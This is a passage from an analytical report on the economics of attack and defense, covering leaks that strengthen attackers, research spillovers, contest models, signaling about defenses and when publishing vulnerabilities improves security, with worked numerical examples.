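The attacker's response can also help the defender at every level of spending. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker that invests in its own capability, where prevention reduces the return on that investment. In the main numerical example, the attacker's best investment is 4 · exp(−P), where P is the amount of prevention. This investment falls by 98% over the range shown. Harm is proportional to exp(−2P), because prevention blocks attacks directly and leaves the attacker with less capability. One unit of prevention therefore cuts harm by 86%, compared with 63% from the direct effect alone.

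This result differs from Ebel and Mitra's because prevention here always reduces the payoff to another unit of capability, so the attacker never has a reason to compensate. Prevention can also reduce harm even if it helps the attacker somewhat. If it multiplied the cost of capability by exp(−λP), harm would still fall as long as λ was below 2 (this report's own calculation). If the attacker's investment were instead fixed and prevention multiplied its capability by exp(λP), the benefit would disappear at a λ of only 1.

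Other attackers respond by looking for a method that the defense doesn't cover. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026), a study of future mobile networks, considers a defense that makes all known attack routes less productive. Some attackers leave because the routes no longer earn back their fixed costs. But as the known routes get worse, an attacker gains more by discovering a new one.

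A numerical example, with numbers chosen for this report, shows how this can hurt the defender. In the 6G model, the attacker's payoff before fixed costs is proportional to the square of a route's yield. If the payoff is half the square, fixed costs are 3, and known routes yield 4, an attack brings in 8 and leaves a profit of 5. The defender then cuts the yield to 2, which turns the profit into a loss of 1, and ordinary attackers quit. A more capable attacker can pay 8 to find a new route with a yield of 5, for a profit of 1.5. Without the new defense, this attacker would have stayed with the known routes and earned 5, so the defense leads it to a route that yields more than the known ones originally did.

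The capable attacker has lost money, so this isn't a leak, but that attacker may do the defender more harm than before. More defense can raise risk without helping the attacker if it blocks the cheap attacks and leaves a more damaging one open. This doesn't happen in the ratio form or in Ebel and Mitra's model, because the attacker there has only one method and chooses only how much to use it.

The defender can also benefit when the attacker changes its method. Bono considers a firm that compares warnings from all its systems, which makes an attack across many of them easier to spot. An attacker with much to gain, such as a foreign state, may switch to simpler, weaker attacks on one system at a time instead of giving up.

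Bono also argues that defense might draw an attacker in. If adopting AI carries a fixed cost, enough defensive investment can make unprofitable AI attacks profitable, because it gives the attacker's AI more defenses to erode. Bono suggests this may be how the AI arms race in security began, since the fixed cost is now close to zero. Once both sides use AI, the attacker's best investment typically rises with the defense at first and then falls, but it stays high if the attacker's AI erodes defenses quickly.

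### A leak of strength

None of these models gives the attacker part of what the defender buys. To add a leak at rate σ, suppose the raiders value success at G and pay c for each unit of their own effort, with no limit on what they can spend. In the ratio form, they choose a to maximize

G · (a + σd) / (a + σd + θd) − ca

Let A be their total strength, a + σd. Their bill is then cA minus cσd, and the second term is a saving that doesn't depend on how much effort they choose. So the raiders aim for the same total strength whether or not there is a leak:

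A = √(Gθd/c) − θd

They buy only what the town hasn't already given them. Each unit of leaked strength replaces one unit of their own effort, and their chance of success is the same as without a leak:

p = 1 − √(cθd/G)

This holds until the leak alone supplies all the strength the attacker wants, at d = Gθ/[c(θ + σ)²]. Beyond that point, the attacker can't reduce its own effort any further, and the leak begins to matter. The derivation and the calculations in the rest of this part are original to this report.

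The table uses a prize of 100, with c and θ at 1 and σ at 0.25.

| Defensive spending | Leaked strength | Raiders' own effort, no leak | Raiders' own effort, with leak | Chance of success, no leak | Chance of success, with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 16 | 15 | 80% | 80% |
| 16 | 4 | 24 | 20 | 60% | 60% |
| 36 | 9 | 24 | 15 | 40% | 40% |
| 64 | 16 | 16 | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 81 | 20.25 | 9 | 0 | 10% | 20% |
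| 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 20% |

Up to d = 64, risk falls as it would without the leak. It then stays at 20%, a level that risk from an attacker with fixed effort approaches only as defensive spending grows without limit. Without the leak, the town could have deterred the raiders completely by spending 100.

The floor mainly affects towns that have a lot to lose and so need to be very safe. A town that would lose 150 should spend about 56 with or without the leak, because it would never want to spend as much as 64. The leak raises the lowest total of spending and expected damage from 100 to 104 for a town that would lose 200, and from 100 to 264 for one that would lose 1,000.

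Raiders replace their own effort one-for-one with leaked strength in any contest where the two simply add together, not just in the ratio form, provided every unit of effort costs the same. If each extra unit costs more than the last, raiders stop buying their most expensive units but cut their effort by less than the amount leaked, so they end up stronger.

The argument also assumes that the raiders have already decided to attack. Suppose they must first pay a fixed cost of 10 for horses and guides. Without the leak, their profit before this cost falls below 10 once the town spends about 47, and they stay home. With the leak, they save money on every unit the town provides, so their profit before this cost never falls below 20 and they attack however much the town spends. The leak doesn't make active raiders more dangerous below d = 64, but it can make raiding worthwhile when it otherwise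 wouldn't be.

The attackers may also redirect the effort they save. At d = 36, the leak saves them 9 units, which could go toward a raid on another town. This would make no difference to the first town, but the region as a whole might be less safe.

### A leak that makes attacks cheaper

An attacker that captures a crate of rifles gains a fixed amount of strength, which it can use to replace effort it was going to make anyway. Capturing a rifle factory is worse for the defender because it lowers the cost of every future rifle, which gives the attacker a reason to increase its effort rather than cut back.

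Let the unit cost depend on defensive spending, and write it c(d). In the ratio form, the attacker's chance of success becomes

p = 1 − √(θ · d · c(d)/G)

More defense lowers this chance only if it raises the product d · c(d), which happens when a 1% rise in defensive spending cuts the attacker's unit cost by less than 1% (this report's own working, as are the examples below). If the cut is exactly 1%, the defender gains nothing, and if it is larger, the extra spending makes the defender less safe.

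Suppose the prize is 100, θ is 1 and each unit of defense lowers the attacker's unit cost by about 4%, so that c = exp(−0.04d). A 1% rise in defense spending then cuts that cost by 0.04d percent. The cut is small at first and reaches 1% at d = 25, where the attacker's chance of success is lowest.

| Defensive spending | Attacker's unit cost | Chance of success, no leak | Chance of success, with leak |
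|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 68% | 74% |
| 25 | 0.37 | 50% | 70% |
| 50 | 0.14 | 29% | 74% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0% | 86% |

No amount of spending brings the attacker's chance of success below about 70%. A defender who spends 100, which would have deterred every attack without the leak, is less safe than one who spends 10. Spending d = 25 is best only if the money is free. A defender who stands to lose 100 should spend only about 8, because the next unit would prevent less damage than it costs. Without the leak, the same defender should spend 25.

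The attacker's spending is a poor measure of the danger here. At d = 25, the attacker spends about 21 with the leak and 25 without it, but the smaller sum buys 57 units of strength instead of 25. Someone who tracked only spending would conclude that the defense was discouraging the attacker.

### A leak that raises the prize

If defensive spending d also raises the attacker's prize, G(d), the attacker's chance of success depends on d · c(d)/G(d), where c(d) is the attacker's unit cost. A 1% rise in spending lowers that chance only if the resulting percentage fall in unit cost and percentage rise in the prize add up to less than 1%. For example, if spending 1% more cuts the unit cost by 0.6% and raises the prize by 0.6%, the attack becomes more likely to succeed, although either effect alone would have left it less likely to.

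For a prize leak, this condition isn't enough to show that people are safer, because a successful attack now does more damage. Suppose a vault starts with 100 units of silver, and each unit of security spending attracts 2 more units of silver. With c and θ at 1, the robbers' chance of success falls from 100% to 71% at d = 10 and 50% at d = 50. The expected loss of silver falls at first, from 100 to about 85 near d = 10. But by d = 50 the vault holds 200 units, so the expected loss is back to 100, and at d = 100 it is 127.

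The bank might still be right to build the vault if the silver would have been less safe at home. It has to consider what would have happened to the new deposits without the vault. If it looked only at its own vault, it could overestimate or underestimate the benefit of building it.

### Discovery and repair in AI security

A defender can also reduce what an attacker gains from a break-in by shortening the time the system stays compromised. Majumdar and Chavan include this in their 2026 model of AI security, where, besides the result on testing every possible attack, they study a race to find a single flaw. The defender first pays for a discovery rate m and a repair rate μ. The attacker observes both and commits to an amount of search effort. The attack fails if the defender finds the flaw first; otherwise, the system stays compromised for an average time of 1/μ.

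The attacker gains v for each unit of time that the system is compromised. Each unit of its effort costs c and adds r to its own discovery rate. After the attacker's best response, the probability of compromise is

p = 1 − √(mμc/(vr))

or zero if this is negative. The attacker gives up when mμ reaches vr/c. The formula has the same square root as the ratio form with a responsive attacker, with v/μ as the prize. So the defender can deter the attacker by finding flaws sooner, by repairing them faster or by a mixture of the two.

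In Majumdar and Chavan's main illustration, v is 4, the other four quantities start at 1, and the defender loses 8 per unit of compromised time. Without new spending, the attacker succeeds half the time. If an extra unit of discovery costs 1.5 and an extra unit of repair costs 2, the defender should raise m to 1.09 and μ to 1.63. The probability of compromise then falls to one-third and the expected time under compromise falls from 0.5 to about 0.2, but the attacker keeps trying. Full deterrence is worth its price here only if an extra unit of discovery costs at most 1 or an extra unit of repair costs at most 0.25.

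Faster repair can be valuable even when it doesn't make compromise less likely. In another example, each unit of attack effort costs only 0.25 and defensive improvements are cheaper. A defender who can improve only discovery accepts a 58% chance of compromise, with an expected duration of 0.58. A defender who can also improve repair accepts the same chance but cuts the expected duration to 0.25. These figures illustrate the model and don't come from data on real attacks.

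Majumdar and Chavan don't include a leak, but this report uses their formula to work out the effect of one. Suppose the defender publishes a testing tool that doubles both its own discovery rate and the attacker's search productivity r. Then m/r doesn't change, and neither does the probability of compromise. The tool helps the defender only if it raises the defender's discovery rate by a larger percentage than the attacker's search productivity. Faster repair doesn't help the attacker search for flaws, and it also lowers the reward for winning the race.

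### Rich and poor attackers

A poor attacker would make more effort if it had more money. It spends its whole budget even when the defense changes, so for most purposes it behaves like a fixed attacker. A rich attacker has money left when it stops, because more effort would cost more than it would gain. The table compares the two against a defense of 16, with a prize of 100, a budget of 5 for the poor attacker, and θ and c both equal to 1 before any leak (this report's own working).

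| What the defense gives away | Rich attacker's chance of success | Poor attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 24% |
| 4 units of strength | 60% | 36% |
| Half off the cost of effort | 72% | 38% |
| A prize twice as large | 72% | 24% |

The poor attacker gains most from free strength because it adds all of it to what it already had, while the rich attacker uses it to spend less. A larger prize gives the rich attacker a reason to spend more, but the poor one is already spending all it can. Cheaper effort helps both, because the poor attacker can buy more with its budget and the rich one finds additional effort worthwhile.

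The rich attacker is still more dangerous in every row. But a defender worried about a well-funded state may lose little if that state obtains some equipment, since it could have bought the equipment anyway. The same loss to a small gang could raise the gang's chance of success by half. This reasoning applies only to things the attacker could have bought. If the leak contains something that money could not buy, such as a secret design, it does not replace the attacker's own effort, even if the attacker is rich.

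## How much a defender will spend when rivals share the benefit

A defender may spend less if it expects some of its spending to help others. Economists have studied this choice mainly among firms in the same industry and among contestants for the same prize. They use the term "spillover" for a benefit that one party's spending gives another without payment. A leak is a spillover that reaches an attacker, and some of the results change because an attacker differs from a business rival.

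### Research that rivals can copy

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms make the same product. Each first chooses an amount of research, x, and then decides how much to produce. A unit of research lowers a firm's own unit cost by 1 and its rival's by β (beta), which lies between 0 and 1. Firm i's unit cost is therefore

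initial cost − xᵢ − βxⱼ

Research has diminishing returns because its cost, γx²/2, rises with the square of the amount, x. The firms can choose how much research to do separately, each maximizing its own profit, or jointly, maximizing their combined profit. Either way, they still compete for customers.

Each unit of a rival's research lowers a firm's costs by β. It also lowers the rival's own costs by a full unit, so the rival produces more and pushes the price down. In this model the net effect on the firm's output is proportional to 2β − 1, so the rival's research helps the firm if β is above 0.5 and hurts it if β is below 0.5. Firms that choose separately ignore their effect on each other, so they do less research than cooperating firms when spillovers are large and more when spillovers are small.

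The table applies the model's formulas to a market chosen for this report. The initial unit cost is 100, nobody would pay more than 200, each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1, and γ is 4. The last column counts customers' gains as well as profits.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, chosen separately | Research per firm, chosen jointly | Research per firm, best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
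| 0.1 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 16.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 43.3 |

As the spillover parameter β rises from 0.1 to 0.9, research becomes more valuable to the two firms together, but firms choosing separately cut it by about two-fifths. Spillovers cause this underinvestment because each firm weighs the cost of its research against only its own share of the benefit.

The case for cooperation is weaker when little spills over. When β is 0.4 or less, firms that compete in both research and production come closest to the social optimum. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) reported this in an erratum under the same title, which corrected an inverted inequality that had made full collusion look like the best available arrangement for research. The erratum also suggests that general, early-stage research spills over more than specific product development, and that standardized products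 make copying easier. Partners who share a laboratory may have a β of 1.

Some evidence suggests that cooperation works as the model predicts. *R&D Spillovers through RJV Cooperation* finds that research joint ventures soften the harm from market rivalry and help members absorb one another's research, after allowing for firms choosing whether to join.

### Contests in which effort helps the opponent

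Firms in a market can both prosper, but only one side can win a contest. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, study two identical players who compete for a prize W under the ratio form. In their "input spillover" case, each side's effort also benefits its opponent. The winner receives W plus β₁ times the loser's effort, the loser receives β₂ times the winner's effort, and both pay for their own effort. Each side then spends

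W / (4 − β₁ + β₂)

The table gives the results for a prize of 100.

| Benefit to winner (β₁) | Benefit to loser (β₂) | Effort by each side | Expected profit of each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 50 |

The signs follow from what a player gains by winning instead of losing, which is W + (β₁ − β₂)x, where x is the opponent's effort. Identical players each spend a quarter of this gain. A benefit that only the winner receives raises the gain, so both sides spend more, while a benefit for the loser lowers it, so both spend less. With β₁ at 0.5, the gain is 114.3 and each player spends 28.6.

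When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, every unit of effort gives the opponent a full unit of benefit, yet neither side spends less than it would without spillovers. Each side receives the benefit whether it wins or loses, so the benefit doesn't affect how hard it should try. A spillover discourages effort here only if losers get more of it than winners.

Very large consolation prizes can lead identical players to spend different amounts, with one free riding on the other. Chowdhury and Sheremeta's *Multiple Equilibria in Tullock Contests* shows that this can happen when β₂ exceeds β₁ by more than 4. For a prize of 100, with β₁ at 1 and β₂ at 6, both players may spend 11.1, or one may spend 14.5 and the other 5.5. The smaller spender then expects a profit of about 89 and the larger one about 71 (this report's calculation). Few leaks are likely to help the loser this much, since the loser has to gain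 more than four units for every unit the winner spends.

When firms cut research, they and their customers lose cheaper products, whereas contestants for a fixed prize who cut their effort waste less on deciding who gets it. With β₂ at 1, each contestant saves 5 by cutting effort and also gains an average of 10 from its opponent's effort, so its expected profit rises from 25 to 40. For a defender, lower spending has mixed effects, because its spending is part of a wasteful contest but may also prevent real damage.

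### When one side moves first

In the models above, spillovers affect what the players earn. In *Second, But Not Last* (Guerra and Parisi, 2024), spillovers affect the chance of winning, as a leak of attacking strength does. Three players compete for a prize worth 1, and each unit of one player's effort also counts as α units for each player it helps. For instance, a candidate in a primary election may spend money persuading voters of an idea that later candidates can also use.

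If all three choose their spending simultaneously, each spends 2(1 − α)/[9(1 + 2α)]. This is 0.222 without spillovers (α = 0), 0.127 when α is 0.2, and zero when α is 1, because spending then helps everyone equally.

If they move in turn, the help flows only from earlier players to later ones. The first player spends 0.359 whatever the value of α, the next spends 0.262 − 0.359α, and the last spends 0.166 − 0.622α. Both reductions match the help received, so the later players end up with the same total strength as without spillovers. Raiders in the ratio form also replaced their own effort one-for-one with leaked strength. The replacement again has a limit, because once α reaches 0.267, the last player gets all the strength it wants from earlier players and spends nothing.

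Guerra and Parisi conclude that the first player earns the least once α passes 0.087. This happens because the others save money, while the first player's chance of winning stays at 46% and its profit at 0.096. But if everyone moved at once, the first player would earn more, about 0.206 when α is 0.2.

The paper's formulas do not support its other conclusion, that moving second is always better than moving last. At α = 0.2, the paper reports profits of 0.183 for the second player and 0.174 for the last. Added to the first player's 0.096, these exceed the prize minus what the three players spend. By this report's calculation, putting the paper's effort levels into its profit formulas gives 0.142 for the second player and 0.169 for the last, and the last player earns more than the second whenever α is above about 0.1.

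Studies of firms' research also find advantages in waiting. Marini (2011) finds that following becomes extremely profitable when knowledge leaks mainly from the leader to the follower, which makes research alliances hard to sustain unless the partners delay their joint investment. But a follower can invest more than the leader if enough of the leader's work reaches it, according to *Leader, follower. Strategic investments with asymmetric spillovers*. De Bondt and Henriques (1995), in *Strategic Investment with Asymmetric Spillovers*, let firms announce whether they will lead or follow. In their model, a firm that absorbs large spillovers leads when the other can absorb only small ones.

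These findings seem to conflict with Zhuang and Bier's advice that defenders should move first and advertise what they have done. With one defender and one attacker, the advice holds even when safety spending also helps the attacker, for the reason they gave: the defender can still commit to the amount it would have spent in simultaneous play. Guerra and Parisi's first player cannot do this, because it loses the help it would otherwise receive from the others by moving first, and because the second player can influence the third. A defender whose spending helps the attacker may prefer the attacker's position, but it gains nothing by hiding that spending unless the attacker's benefit depends on seeing it.

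### Contests that the stronger side always wins

In an all-pay contest, both sides pay for their effort and the stronger performance wins for certain. This is the limiting case as Hirshleifer's m grows without bound. An opponent could beat any predictable effort by spending slightly more, so the players choose at random. With a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, two identical players each choose an amount between 0 and 100, all equally likely, and expect no profit.

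*All-pay contests with performance spillovers* (Xiao, 2018) analyzes contests in which one player's performance changes another's costs. If the change is additive, the rival's performance raises or lowers a player's costs by an amount that doesn't depend on how hard that player tries. Xiao shows that such a contest has exactly one equilibrium, and extends the result to two-player contests where the rival's performance multiplies the player's costs.

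Betto and Thomas (2024) explain in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers* that an additive spillover doesn't change anyone's effort, but a multiplicative spillover does because it changes the cost of each unit of effort. In the example with a prize of 100, if each unit of a rival's performance reduced a player's costs by 0.2, both players would compete as before and each would be 10 better off on average. If the spillover were multiplicative and a rival halved a player's costs on average, that player would compete as if its unit cost were 0.5. The captured rifles were an additive spillover, and the captured rifle factory was a multiplicative one.

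Betto and Thomas themselves study spillovers that change the value of the prize. They find that a player with higher costs and a lower value for the prize can sometimes earn more than its opponent. In their main example, a performance of s costs one player s² and the other s. Performances stay below 0.9, so the first player always pays less. The prize is worth

2/5 + 1 / (1 + exp[λ(2y − 1)])

to the winner, where y is the loser's performance and λ sets the size of the spillover. At λ = 0 the prize is always worth 0.9, and the low-cost player earns 0.09 while its opponent earns nothing. Once λ passes about 1.49, only the high-cost player makes a profit.

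The reversal depends on the cost of an extra unit of effort. Above a performance of 0.5, an extra unit costs the low-cost player more than it costs its opponent, even though the low-cost player's total cost is smaller. The high-cost player therefore chooses high performances relatively often, which sharply reduces what its opponent could win. The low-cost player responds by sometimes not competing. Both players value the prize equally in this example, but at high λ the high-cost player would keep its advantage even if its prize were slightly smaller. A player might even choose a more expensive technology. If both start with costs of s², neither makes a profit, but a player that switched to the costlier s would make one.

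Betto and Thomas prove that when both players value the prize in the same way and one always has higher costs, the high-cost player can profit only if more effort by one side sometimes makes the prize worth less to the other. A defender who burns the crops as an invader approaches might benefit in this way, but a leak that makes the target richer gives no such advantage.

### From rivals to attackers

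Most of these models assume two similar parties that help each other and want the same thing. Here, a leak helps only the attacker, which wants to take what the defender wants to keep. Some models of firms drop the symmetry. *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research Joint Ventures* (Amir and Wooders, 1997) finds that when research spills over in only one direction, identical firms always end up doing different amounts of it, one as an innovator and the other as an imitator. An imitator still differs from an attacker, because it does not usually want to destroy the innovator.

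To test Chowdhury and Sheremeta's result on a defender, we assume that only the attacker benefits from the other side's effort. The attacker's prize and the defender's potential loss are both 100, and both sides choose their effort at the same time under the ratio form. The calculations in this part are our own.

| What the attacker gains per unit of defense | Defender's spending | Attacker's effort | Attacker's chance of success |
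|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.5 if the attack succeeds | 24.9 | 28.0 | 53% |
| 1 if the attack fails | 24.5 | 18.5 | 43% |

The attacker's effort changes in the direction Chowdhury and Sheremeta's formula predicts, but the defender's spending barely changes. In the symmetric contest, each side's effort changed because its own gain from winning changed. Here the defender stands to lose 100 in every case and takes the attacker's effort as given.

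A defender who moves first takes the attacker's reply into account. If a successful attacker gains 0.5 per unit of defense, the defender cuts its spending from 25 to 19 and accepts a 58% chance of a successful attack. If the attacker instead gains 1 per unit only when it does not win, the defender should spend 50, which prevents the attack altogether. Without that benefit, deterrence would cost 100. Raiders who sell their sheep in the town's market would lose that market by sacking the town, so a road that brings them to market makes peace more attractive. The same road can therefore encourage or discourage an attack, depending on whether raiders profit more from it in war or in peace.

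If a successful attacker gains 0.5 per unit of defense in an all-pay contest, average defensive spending falls from 50 to about 38, even though both sides choose at the same time. The attacker now values winning more than the defender does, so the defender spends nothing about 19% of the time. The attacker's average effort stays at 50, and its chance of success rises from 50% to 62%. Whether leaks make defenders spend less therefore depends on both who moves first and how decisive an advantage is.

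Betto and Thomas also apply their model to an invasion, where the spillover runs the other way because the attacker's effort destroys part of the territory it hopes to take. With equal costs and almost no destruction, the attacker wins about half the time. If each unit of attack destroys as much value as it costs, the attacker wins only 31% of the time, because a harder attack leaves less to win. They suggest this is another reason defending is often easier than attacking. A spillover that makes the target more valuable weakens this protection.

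The weaker side may gain most when effort increases the prize. In *Asymmetric endogenous prize contests*, Damianov, Sanders and Yildizparlak give one player a head start and let both players' efforts add to the prize. The underdog spends more than the favorite but still wins less often. It also spends more, and wins more often, than it would for a fixed prize. This might carry over to a weak attacker facing a well-protected target, although the model assumes that both players seek the same prize and that each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

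The result on research carries over best when the parties sharing the benefit are other defenders. Companies that pool warnings about attacks resemble d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's firms with a high β. Bono expects each company to contribute too little to such a pool, because it pays the full cost of its contribution and receives only a share of the benefit. Bono argues this by analogy and formally derives only the opposite problem, in which each company spends too much to avoid being the most attractive target because private defenses divert attackers to others.

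AI companies face a similar conflict over safety research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that they may overinvest to take business from rivals, or underinvest because rivals share the benefits. The evidence from other industries is thin. One study found that more concentrated industries invested more in controlling pollution, but later work contradicted it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that insurers could help by centralizing safety research, since an insurer that covers many companies would capture more of the benefit.

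The argument for spending more reverses when the beneficiary is an attacker. Cooperating firms do more research when the spillover, β, is high because they count each other's gains as benefits. But a town that would spend less on a road because it helps raiders is not underinvesting, since the raiders' gain is a loss to both the town and its neighbors. If the raiders use the road mostly to reach other towns, the council will build too much of it because it ignores the harm to those towns. A published tool for finding software flaws can help both other defenders and attackers, so its maker may spend too little or too much, and the size of the spillover alone doesn't determine which.

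## Defense that tells the attacker where to strike

A company that publishes a tool for finding software flaws knows that attackers may use it. Defenders can also inform attackers without publishing anything, because anyone who watches where the guards go can guess which places their commander is worried about. Unlike the captured rifles in the earlier examples, this information doesn't add to the attacker's strength, but it lets the attacker use that strength more effectively.

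### A defender who knows which site is weak

In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, Powell (2007) studies a defender who must divide its resources among sites before a terrorist group decides where to strike. Only the defender knows how vulnerable each site is. Extra guards at a very vulnerable site reduce the loss if it is attacked, but they may also reveal its weakness and so make an attack there more likely.

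Powell treats this as a signaling game, in which one player has private information and the other draws conclusions from what that player does. *Choosing What to Protect When Attacker Resources and Asset Valuations Are Uncertain* (Hausken, 2014) summarizes a version with two sites, in which only the defender knows how vulnerable the first site is. The defender divides its resources between the sites, and the attacker then picks a target. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes the site it believes is more promising, and its beliefs are consistent with how defenders behave. No defender can reduce its expected loss by dividing its resources differently.

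Powell finds that the defender generally "pools", dividing its resources in the same way whatever it knows, so the attacker learns nothing from where the guards are placed. This result requires that one more guard reduce the risk at a more vulnerable site by no more than it would at a less vulnerable one.

An example with numbers chosen for this report shows how pooling works. A defender has ten guards for two sites, each worth 100 to both the defender and the attacker. Site 1 is either weak or sound, and the attacker considers each possibility equally likely.

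| Site | Chance that an attack succeeds with no guards | Reduction per guard |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1, if weak | 85% | 1 point |
| Site 1, if sound | 55% | 3 points |
| Site 2 | 70% | 2 points |

Suppose first that the attacker knows the condition of site 1. If the site is weak, the defender's best choice is to send all ten guards there. An attack on site 1 then succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 70% at site 2, so the attacker strikes site 1 and the defender expects to lose 75. If site 1 is sound, the defender sends one guard there and nine to site 2. An attack on either site then succeeds 52% of the time, and the expected loss is 52. The average loss over the two cases is 63.5. A defender who posted its guards this way would lose the same amount against an attacker who knew nothing beforehand, because the attacker could infer the condition of site 1 from the number of guards there.

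Now suppose the defender always sends five guards to each site. An attack on site 1 succeeds 80% of the time if the site is weak and 40% if it is sound. The attacker can't tell which, so its average chance of success at site 1 is 60%, the same as at site 2, and it has no reason to prefer either. If it picks a site by coin toss, the defender's expected loss is 70 when site 1 is weak and 50 when it is sound. Both are lower than before, and the average is 60.

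A defender whose site 1 is weak doesn't gain by sending more guards there. If it sent all ten, an attack would have a 75% chance of success at site 1 and a 70% chance at site 2, so the defender would lose at least 70 whatever the attacker concluded. Smaller increases don't help either. If the attacker sees a sixth guard at site 1, it becomes about 60% confident that the site is weak, which is just enough to offset the deterrent effect of the extra guard. The attacker can't treat extra guards as proof of weakness, because a defender with a sound site would like to draw an attack that would usually fail.

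The even split no longer works if an extra guard reduces the risk more at a weak site than at a sound one. Suppose each guard reduces the risk by 3 points at a weak site and by 1 point at a sound one, and the chances with five guards present are the same as before. A defender with a weak site can now send nine guards there, which brings the risk at both sites to 68%. It then loses 68 whatever the attacker believes, compared with 70 if it hides its knowledge. This agrees with Powell's finding that the need to protect the weak site may outweigh the need for secrecy in such cases.

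The drawback of pooling is that the defender can't use what it knows. In the first example, a defender that could hide its guards altogether would reduce the average loss from 60 to 58. Adding two visible guards, split evenly, would achieve the same reduction (this report's calculation).

### When to hide precautions and when to show them

Zhuang and Bier advised defenders to advertise their investments, but in their model each side knows the other's values and costs. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) lets the defender keep some of this information private. In each period, the defender chooses between short-term measures, such as police patrols, and lasting ones. It can disclose its choice truthfully, keep it secret or lie about it.

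Their simulations include cases where a defender does better with secrecy or lies even though telling the truth would cost less. For example, a poorly protected defender can pretend to be better protected. This works only once if the attacker learns each period's defenses at the start of the next. It can work for longer if the defenses stay hidden, although the attacker also learns from whether its attacks succeed.

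Whether disclosure can help also depends on what the attacker stands to lose. In *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*, Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015) prove that a defender should reveal nothing when every gain to the attacker is an equal loss to the defender. The two-site example is a contest of this kind. But most attackers also have something of their own to lose, such as the effort wasted on a failed attack, and a defender can use this to discourage them.

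Rabinovich and colleagues illustrate this with a wildlife reserve that has two lowland pastures and two mountain pastures. Its two rhinos graze either in the lowlands or in the mountains, one on each pasture. Each morning, the ranger learns which area they are in and guards one pasture. A poacher gains 2 from reaching an unguarded rhino, loses 1 if the ranger is there, loses 0.5 on a trip to an empty pasture, and gets nothing by staying home. The ranger loses 10 if the poacher kills a rhino.

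Suppose the rhinos choose the lowlands on 55% of days. If the ranger says nothing and guards one of the two occupied pastures at random, a trip to the lowlands earns the poacher 0.05 on average. The poacher therefore goes every day, and the ranger's average loss is 2.75.

The ranger can do better by announcing the rhinos' location on one day in ten, always a day when they are in the lowlands. On the other days the ranger says nothing, and the poacher, who knows this rule, concludes that the lowlands and the mountains are equally likely. A trip on those days earns nothing on average, so the poacher has no reason to go. The ranger loses an average of 5 on days with an announcement, but only 0.5 per day overall (this report's calculation from the paper's payoffs). The scheme depends on the poacher believing that the ranger follows the rule. In the paper's story, public records make it possible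 to check this.

Other studies find reasons to reveal precautions when the uncertainty is about something else. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2005) considers a defender who doesn't know which targets the attacker prefers. Protecting one location makes attacks on the others more likely, and the defender uses this to steer the attacker, sometimes by leaving a location undefended. This works only if the attacker can see the defenses. *Risks and Benefits of Signaling Information System Characteristics to Strategic Attackers* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2009) finds that well-protected computer systems can deter attackers by signaling how secure they are, since attackers who want money prefer easier targets. Some of this benefit comes from shifting attacks to less secure neighbors.

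Hausken's review also describes Bernhardt and Polborn's result that a country should conceal its defenses and distribute them at random if it values its targets about equally. Together, these results suggest showing strong defenses to an attacker who might not attack, and hiding differences between sites from an attacker who will strike one of them anyway.

### When publishing a weakness makes people safer

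Defenders often have to publish what they know because the people who could fix a weakness don't work for them. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, ask when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They distinguish target-specific information, which reveals weaknesses the government already knows about, from general information, which either side could analyze to find new weaknesses.

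Both kinds can help the defender. Public reports by US government auditors about weak security at nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. Two researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to find a problem in US border screening and propose a solution, which the border program began to adopt. Shapiro and Siegel conclude that releasing information is often better when society can make more use of it than terrorists can. But of the 186 homeland security officials they surveyed, 67% reported that the use of labels restricting unclassified information had increased since 2000, and only five reported a decrease.

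*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists in more detail what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders. The harm is small if attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. The benefit depends on whether defenders would have the knowledge anyway, whether they can turn it into a solution, and how easily that solution can reach everyone who needs it.

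These factors can be combined into a condition (this report's own working). Let h be the chance that attackers could exploit the weakness without the publication, and u the chance that publication enables attackers who otherwise couldn't. Let f be the share of the remaining vulnerable systems that defenders fix because of the publication. Expected harm is proportional to h without publication and to [h + (1 − h)u](1 − f) with it. Publication therefore lowers harm if

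f > (1 − h)u / [h + (1 − h)u]

The right-hand side is the chance that an attacker who can exploit the weakness after publication can do so only because it was published. The share of systems that defenders fix must be larger than this chance.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. The only complete fix for the locks was to replace the whole master-key system, building by building. The table uses invented numbers to apply the condition to both cases.

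| Weakness | h | u | Share that defenders must fix | Share they do fix | Harm after publication, as a multiple of harm before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | 0.6 | 0.5 | 25% | 72% | 0.4 |
| Master-key locks | 0.2 | 0.8 | 76% | 10% | 3.8 |

Publishing the weakness is worse for the locks because fewer attackers would have discovered it themselves, more can use it after reading about it, and few building owners will pay to fix it.

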